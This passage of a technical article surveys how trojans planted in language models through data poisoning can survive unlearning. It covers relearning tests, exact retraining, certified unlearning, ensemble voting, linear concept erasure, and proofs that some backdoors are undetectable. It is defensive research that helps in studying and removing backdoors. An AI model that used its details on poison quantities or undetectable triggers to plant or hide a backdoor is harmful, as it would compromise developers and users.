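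The results were different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. One method still had a high recovery rate, but the other two had rates below 35%. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model scored nearly 100%, a recovery rate of about 31% would be possible with no knowledge of the birthdays. The two methods with low rates therefore seem to have removed most of the birthdays from the weights.

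Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easier to reverse, though they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. Hernandez's trojans also came from fine-tuning, so a repair that erased them might only hide a trojan that an attacker had planted in pre-training.

The same design could work for several trojans planted together. Suppose a developer repairs Hernandez's model, retrains it on the Alpha and Beta trojans, and then enters "Delta". If Delta's own sentence appears, the weights must have stored it, because the retraining examples don't contain it. The developer hardly needs a reference model when the sentence is so unusual.

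A developer who tried this would need to take some precautions:

- **Count only the held-out trojan's own followup.** After retraining on Alpha, the model may respond to "Delta" with Alpha's sentence, which shows only that it has confused the triggers.
- **Plant many trojans.** Only three of Hernandez's five were injected, so even if each took a turn as the held-out trojan, there would be only three results. Drawing more completions of the same trigger would not add independent cases.
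- **Use a reference model for behavioural followups.** Retraining on several refusal trojans could teach any model to refuse after a strange word, including one that it had never seen as a trigger.
- **Include a positive control.** Deeb and Roger built one by teaching a model birthdays through the first half of its layers and then training only the second half to hide them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised it to 83% on the others, so the test can detect hidden facts.

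The design could still miss a latent trojan. Deeb and Roger expect their test to fail if the unlearning hides each fact in a separate part of the model. This could well happen with trojans with fixed sentences, because Bouger and colleagues found that unlearning other types of trojan usually left such sentences working. Recovery may also fail to spread from one trojan to another if removal does not.

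If a trojan is unknown, the developer can run this test only on copies of the model with known trojans, and cannot tell from the results whether the repair has hidden the unknown one.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has repaired two models, A and B, that had the "Alpha" trojan, and neither produces the followup any more. The developer also has a reference model. This table uses invented numbers to show how many poisoned examples each model needs before the trigger works 80% of the time.

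| What the retraining teaches | Model A | Model B | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger and original followup | 20 | 190 | 200 |
| New trigger and original followup | 60 | 195 | 200 |
| Original trigger and new followup | 150 | 185 | 200 |
| New trigger and new followup | 180 | 190 | 200 |

For the original trojan, model A's saving is 1 − 20/200, or 90%, and model B's is 5%. The developer should repeat the test with different random seeds and different poisoned examples. If the reference model's result varied from 170 to 230 between runs, model B's 190 would be indistinguishable from the reference, but model A's 20 would still be far below that range.

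A sceptic could object that model A might relearn the trojan quickly even if the followup were gone. The earlier poisoning may have made the model quicker to learn any link between an odd word and a fixed sentence. Or the model may still treat "Alpha" as special without storing any of the followup.

The other rows of the table help separate these explanations. Model A needs 180 examples to learn an entirely new trojan, so a general readiness to learn trojans accounts for little of the reduction in examples. It needs 150 to learn a new sentence after "Alpha", so the original trigger also has a modest effect. But it needs only 60 to learn the original sentence after a new trigger, which suggests that much of the sentence is still in the weights. With the original trigger it needs only 20, which suggests that part of the link between trigger and sentence survives too. The new triggers and followups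 should match the originals in length and difficulty, because a sentence that is easier to learn would distort the comparison.

Deeb and Roger offer a definition that makes the distinction more precise. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. The unlearning has removed the answer if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the final weights would not be predictably different if the answer had been different. For a trojan, Y can be the attacker's choice of followup. A head start that would be the same for any sentence does not count as stored information about the followup, but a head start specific to the attacker's sentence does.

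This distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know how easily an attacker could compromise the model again. A model that can be compromised with 20 poisoned examples instead of 200 is more vulnerable, whatever the reason. But general vulnerability to new trojans is not evidence that the old trojan remains.

Slow relearning can also be misleading, because some methods deliberately make a model hard to fine-tune and could leave the trojan latent. Deeb and Roger tested one such method, RepNoise. Fine-tuning the treated model recovered as much of the supposedly removed information as fine-tuning the original model did, but only after they searched extensively over training settings.

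The bottom row of the table can reveal such resistance. If model B had needed 1,000 examples for every trojan, old or new, its slow relearning would show only that it was hard to train. In the table, it learns new trojans about as easily as the reference model, so resistance is unlikely to explain the 190. But that number still applies to only one set of training settings. Settings that suit the reference model may be poor for finding what remains in model B, so the developer should search for the best settings for each model separately before comparing how many examples each one needs.

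## What would count as proof of erasure

A developer whose searches and retraining tests all come back negative knows only that those tests found no trojan. A proof of erasure would also have to cover tests that nobody has run or thought of. That requires assumptions, and the proof fails if any of them is false.

The finished weights alone can't prove erasure. Abdullah X (2025) notes in *Unlearning at Scale* that a set of weights does not show whether a particular example ever influenced it. The available guarantees depend on how the models were trained, edited or combined.

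| Guarantee | What it establishes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | The weights do not depend on the removed examples | The removed examples include all the poison |
| Certified unlearning | The repaired model is statistically close to a retrained one | The same, plus mathematical conditions on the training |
| Voting among separately trained models | A limited amount of poison cannot change the answer to a given input | The poison reaches only a limited number of the models |
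| Linear concept erasure | A linear predictor cannot use the activations at one place to predict the trigger's presence better than a constant guess | The developer has representative examples with and without the trigger |

Only exact retraining and certified unlearning are guarantees about what the weights contain.

### Exact retraining

If a developer trains a new model from random starting weights and leaves out every poisoned example, the new weights do not depend on which sentence the attacker chose. They therefore satisfy Deeb and Roger's definition of removal exactly, even though a strong enough perturbation could still make this model, like any other, output the attacker's sentence about a great silence.

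This is the strongest guarantee available, and it needs no test of the model's behaviour. It does need four conditions:

- **The removed examples include all the poison.**
- **None of the remaining data came from the trojaned model.** If that model wrote or selected some of the training text, the followup could return that way.
- **The starting weights are clean.** Repeating only the fine-tuning would leave a trojan from pre-training in place.
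- **The training program and its random numbers are honest.**

The first condition is usually the hardest to meet. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant their gibberish trojan. If a developer found and removed 90% of 2,500 such documents, the remaining 250 could therefore plant the trojan again during a complete retraining. The developer can avoid having to identify each poisoned document by discarding a larger body of data that certainly contains them all, such as everything from one supplier, but this also discards the clean data in it.

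The other obstacle is cost. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) notes that some researchers consider retraining from scratch the only exact method, but says it is often impractical. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of weights. Developers can reduce the cost by dividing the data in advance, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' outputs. They then need to retrain only the models whose data contained poison. This doesn't help developers who have already trained a single model on all the data.

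Abdullah X tested a different approach: replaying a recorded training run. The training program logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and it saves checkpoints. To remove some examples, the developer returns to a checkpoint from before the first of them and repeats the run with a blank in place of each one. With 5% of the examples removed from a run on Pythia 2.8B, all 2,775,208,960 parameters of the replayed model matched those from a separate reference run that also ignored these examples.

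The replay took 52 minutes, compared with 53 for the original run, so it saved almost nothing. If m poisoned examples are scattered at random through one pass over the data, then even with perfectly placed checkpoints

expected share of the run to repeat ≈ m / (m + 1)

This is 95% for 20 examples and 99.6% for 250. Replay saves a lot of work only when all the poison arrived late in training.

The guarantee also covers only training done after the starting checkpoint. The experiment began with published Pythia weights and replayed some further training on a single GPU, so it could not have removed a trojan that those weights already contained. And a developer who did not log the original run cannot replay it.

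### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning sets a slightly lower standard. The repaired model does not have to be identical to a retrained one, only statistically hard to distinguish from it. Let A be the training procedure, D the full training data, M the examples to remove and U the unlearning procedure. Following *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025), U provides (ε, δ)-certified unlearning if, for every set T of possible models,

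P(U(A(D), M) is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D without M) is in T) + δ

P(A(D without M) is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(U(A(D), M) is in T) + δ

The set T stands for any property a model might have. The upper line limits how much more likely the repaired model is to have that property than a retrained model, and the lower line sets the same limit in the other direction. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce models with exactly the same probabilities.

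For a trojan, T could be the set of models that complete "Alpha" with the planted sentence more than 1% of the time, or the set of models that relearn the sentence from 20 examples. The guarantee therefore covers both active and latent trojans, including those that only an unknown test would reveal.

Its usefulness depends on ε. Suppose the probability that a retrained model would have one of these properties is one in a million, and δ is 0.00001.

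| ε | Highest possible probability for the repaired model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0011% |
| 1 | 0.0013% |
| 5 | 0.016% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | No limit, because the formula gives more than 100% |

These probabilities refer to the random choices in training and unlearning, so nobody can check them by inspecting one finished model. The developer must also name the examples in M, so certified unlearning doesn't protect against poison that nobody has found.

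*A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has also gone through the unlearning procedure, with nothing to remove. A procedure that set every weight to zero would meet this definition perfectly, so a certificate of this kind does not show whether the model still works.

Proofs of certified unlearning typically rely on random noise. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) considers a procedure that gets within a distance r of the best possible weights for the remaining data. For ε below 1, it is enough to add noise with standard deviation

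σ = (r / ε) × 2√(2 ln(2/δ))

The noise hides anything the remaining distance might reveal about the removed examples, but its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, that length would be about 220,000 times r with ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001 and ordinary noise of equal strength on every weight. To make the noise small enough to be harmless, the developer would have to get extremely close to the best weights and prove it. Nobody knows the best weights for a language model, and training normally stops well before reaching them.

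*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) gives a guarantee that suits neural networks better. Its method limits the size of the weights or of the training steps (clipping), which bounds the difference the removed examples can have made. It then adds noise over many steps of further training to hide that difference. A developer could in principle apply this to a language model, but the noise needed for a small ε might well ruin the model.

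Nobody appears to have published a useful (ε, δ) certificate that covers all the weights of a language model with billions of parameters. Exact methods have got further, but only when developers planned the training with removal in mind. Besides the replay experiments, Abdullah X cites systems that keep different fine-tuning data in separate adapters or prompts, which limits how much a developer has to retrain.

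### Outvoting the poison

Another kind of guarantee leaves the trojan in place but prevents it from deciding the answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, trains one classifier on each, and has the classifiers vote. The content of each example determines its shard, so adding or removing one example affects only one shard and changes at most one vote.

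In the worst case, each poisoned shard moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. The answer is therefore certain to stay the same for up to

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

poisoned shards, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the developer first subtracts one more vote from the difference.

Suppose that, of 50 classifiers each trained on its own shard, 35 label a message "safe", 14 label it "harmful" and one labels it "unclear". The formula gives 21/2, which rounds down to 10. An attacker who switched 10 "safe" votes to "harmful" would leave "safe" ahead by 25 to 24. Switching an 11th would put "harmful" ahead by 25 to 24 and change the answer.

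If at most 10 shards contain poison, the answer is the same as it would have been without the poison. The developer does not need clean data to calculate this limit. The developer also does not need to know the trigger, because the votes on each new input provide the certificate for that input. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protection extends to inputs containing a trigger, if the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

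But up to 10 of the classifiers could still contain a trojan that works every time, because the certificate shows only that the others outvote them.

It also protects against only small amounts of poison. Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the CIFAR-10 test pictures against nine added or removed training pictures (replacing one counts as two changes), whereas Min and colleagues planted their trojans in the same dataset with about 2,500 poisoned pictures. If 250 poisoned documents were scattered at random over 50 shards, they would probably reach all or nearly all of the shards. Guaranteeing an answer against 250 poisoned shards takes about 500 shards whose models all agree, and each model would then learn from only 1/500 of the data.

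Voting is harder when models write free text. Fifty classifiers choosing among three labels will often agree, but 50 language models may write 50 different answers, leaving no majority to protect. Voting on one token at a time produces more agreement, but each token depends on the ones before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) points out that a certificate for a later token is therefore invalid if poison can change an earlier one.

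A change of wording may also be harmless. If 26 models begin an answer with "You" and 24 with "To", a single poisoned shard could change the first word without making the answer worse. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability (poison cannot change the text at all) from validity (poison cannot produce a particular harmful text). In the earlier example, an attacker must poison 11 shards to change the winner, but 18 to make a label with no votes win.

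They tested validity on agents that choose from 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 shards and trained a small adapter for OLMo-2-1B on each. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agents choose another valid tool call. The agents chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Choosing a tool is close to classification, which helps explain the strong result.

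The guarantees were much weaker for ordinary answers from 20 models trained on human preferences. With basic voting, the text was certain to stay the same for only about six tokens on average when one example was changed, and for half a token or less when nine were. The validity guarantee against a particular harmful answer still covered eight or nine tokens, but it would not cover the same harmful advice in different words.

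Voting may help even when the certificate gives no assurance. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, enough to reach every shard, and the attack's worst-case success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the ensemble. About 10% of the data for each of the ensemble's 20 models was still poisoned, but each had only a twentieth as many poisoned examples as the single model. The drop may therefore be another sign that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

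All of these language models started from the same pre-trained weights, so a trojan in those weights could control every vote, and the unanimous result would produce the largest possible certificate. The guarantee covers only poison in the data that the developer divided into shards. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered trojans among the threats that remain open.

### Erasing what a linear predictor can read

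Linear concept erasure works on activations. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a precise condition for when activations contain no information about a concept that a linear predictor can use. A linear predictor multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Let X be the activations at one place in the model, and let Z record whether the trigger is present. The theorem is that no linear predictor of Z can do better than a constant guess if and only if

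average of X with the trigger = average of X without the trigger

Here "better" means a lower average loss, for any loss function that is convex in the prediction, as the usual training losses are. Equal average inputs for the two groups are sufficient because a linear predictor's average output depends only on its average input. The predictor's average output is then the same for both groups, and with a convex loss, variation around that average can only increase the expected loss.

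The method then makes the smallest change to the activations, in mean squared distance, that satisfies the condition:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P selects the directions correlated with Z, and μ is the overall average. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a yes-or-no concept such as the presence of a trigger, this method removes at most one direction.

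A network can still use information that the theorem does not cover. Suppose one activation is always 0 without the trigger. With the trigger, it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so the condition already holds and LEACE would change nothing. But a single neuron in the next layer that fires when this activation exceeds 0.5 would fire on 90% of triggered inputs and no untriggered ones, which would be enough to set off a trojan. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that a linear score can still rank the two groups when their averages are equal.

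Later layers may also get the information from somewhere else. If the developer edits only the activations at the last token's position, attention in a later layer can read the trigger from its original position. Editing the output of one attention part leaves whatever is already in the residual stream unchanged.

Erasing a concept from one layer can have little effect on a model's predictions. *LEACE* erased linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one layer of BERT at a time. This only slightly affected the model's predictions up to layer 8 and had the largest effect at layer 11. Other researchers had found that linear classifiers could read parts of speech best in earlier layers, so the layer where a classifier can read a concept most easily may not be the one where erasing it matters most.

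Applying the method to every layer in turn has a much larger effect. For LLaMA 7B, it raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. Language models need information about parts of speech, so some damage was unavoidable. *LEACE* calls for tests on narrower concepts, and a trigger is much narrower than part of speech.

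Even then, the guarantee would apply only to the distribution of prompts used to calculate the averages. The developer would also need to know the trigger, and the followup could remain in the weights. NEEDLE's exact constraint on what the edited layers write also applies to only one direction.

*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can keep a model's activations useful for other purposes while preventing every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept from them. In the worst case, a model could store the information in encrypted form.

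### Trojans that no efficient test can find

Cryptography also limits what inspection can prove. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who trains a classifier for a customer. The attacker keeps a secret key that shows how to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants. The paper proves two main results about what the customer can detect.

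| | Testing through inputs and outputs | Inspecting the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the customer has | The ability to query the model | The full model and its training data |
| Result | No efficient method can find even one input on which the trojaned and original models differ | No efficient method can distinguish a trojaned model from an honestly trained one |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of network built on random features |
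| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in graphs are hard to solve |

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, so the results do not rule out a search that would take longer than the age of the universe.

The result about inputs and outputs means that a company using a language model through an online service cannot rule out every possible trojan from the model's answers alone, however many prompts it tries. The theorem is about classifiers, but a language model that answers yes or no can act as one. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that this kind of trojan can survive further training by gradient descent, so fine-tuning does not reliably remove it.

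The result about weights does not cover transformers, the kind of network used in today's language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes later work that extends it to some language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient method can distinguish the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. The same paper constructs trojans in some deep networks that are statistically undetectable from the weights, so even unlimited computing power would not help detect them there.

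None of this shows that ordinary poisoning produces such trojans. In the result about weights, the attacker uses the customer's training data and the normal training algorithm but tampers with the random numbers, so exact retraining requires honest random numbers as well as clean data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could instead prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training correctly, with random numbers the customer can trust. Producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training itself.

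*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that attackers who can only poison data are more limited. Its theorem covers attacks in which the secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. To plant the trojan, the training procedure must learn this rule from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples of the same kind could learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard to plant.

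Experiments on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the theorem. Both the attack and its reconstruction succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, but neither did better than chance when the rule was designed to be as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem is to solve.

This is encouraging for developers worried about poisoned web text, but the theorem assumes that the defender has many inputs correctly labelled as triggered or not. Someone who has downloaded a suspicious model usually has none. Kaneko also stresses that reconstructing the rule is different from detecting or removing a trojan.

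### Removing a trojan without detecting it

A trojan that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Under its standard for success, the output must be essentially the same as that of a clean model chosen independently of the suspect one. This rules out any influence from a trojan, except for small numerical errors in some of the results.

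For example, suppose the correct answer to every input x is 2x + 1, but an attacker has made the model answer 100 when x is 7. Instead of querying the model at 7, the defender can query it at 2 and 4, get 5 and 9, and extend the straight line through those points to find the correct answer, 15. The attacker cannot corrupt many such points without making the model visibly inaccurate.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that removal is possible in three main cases, each of which also requires the suspect model to be accurate enough on average:

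- **The correct answers are close to a linear function.** The defender can get a safe answer for any chosen input with a number of queries that does not grow with the number of input variables.
- **The correct answers are close to a polynomial.** A similar method works, but it can greatly magnify the model's ordinary errors.
- **The correct answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function of yes-or-no inputs.** These include functions that depend on only a few of the inputs, and small decision trees. Here the defender can produce an entire clean model.

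The theorems require only that the suspect model be accurate, which the defender can check on random examples. The important assumptions are about the task, including how the inputs are distributed. The linear and Fourier-heavy cases, for example, require every possible input to be equally likely.

Natural language does not fit any of these cases. Some inputs are much more likely than others, a prompt often has many good completions, and nobody knows a simple formula that relates the right completion for one prompt to those for others. The theorems therefore give no method for cleaning a language model, but they do show that undetectable trojans can sometimes be removed. A defender with enough clean data could also remove any trojan by training a new model, so a removal method is useful only if it takes fewer resources than retraining.

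### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask for less than removal. Their defender sees one input at a time and has to decide whether it is the trigger. They describe the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f from some class of yes-or-no functions.
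2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input, or f* with the trigger, and must tell which.

Drawing the trigger at random is essential, because if the attacker could choose it, planting an undetectable trojan would be too easy.

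If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination of yes and no. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − constant × d × ε)

When ε is far smaller than 1/d, the defender nearly always wins. The attacker then has to choose a function whose output at the trigger is a very unusual exception, so a more typical function that fits the model's other answers will usually give a different output there.

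This guarantee is weak for large neural networks because they can represent so many functions. If d were a billion, for example, the trigger would have to affect far fewer than one input in a billion. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger would be much more common than that for an agent working in a folder whose name contains "anthropic".

The defender's position is worse when computing power is realistically limited. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also prove that, if indistinguishability obfuscation and some basic cryptography are possible, no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Even an efficient defender given the complete circuit and the trigger could then do almost no better than guess.

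A large language model can carry out complicated computations, so no general method is likely to protect against an attacker who can set its weights freely. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation in their proof. They consider it more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already find such models hard to understand.

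They also give an example where examining how a model reaches its answer works better than learning from its outputs. In a small decision tree with evenly distributed inputs, a rare exception must be at the end of an unusually long path, so a defender can recognise a likely trigger by the length of its path, without running the tree on any other input. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for language models.

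Access to the training process could also help. In the proof about circuits, a defender who had the original secret key could easily recognise the trigger. The developer of a language model may have the training data, earlier checkpoints and a record of the random numbers used in training. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this information might be enough to find a trigger even in an obfuscated model, but they leave the question open.
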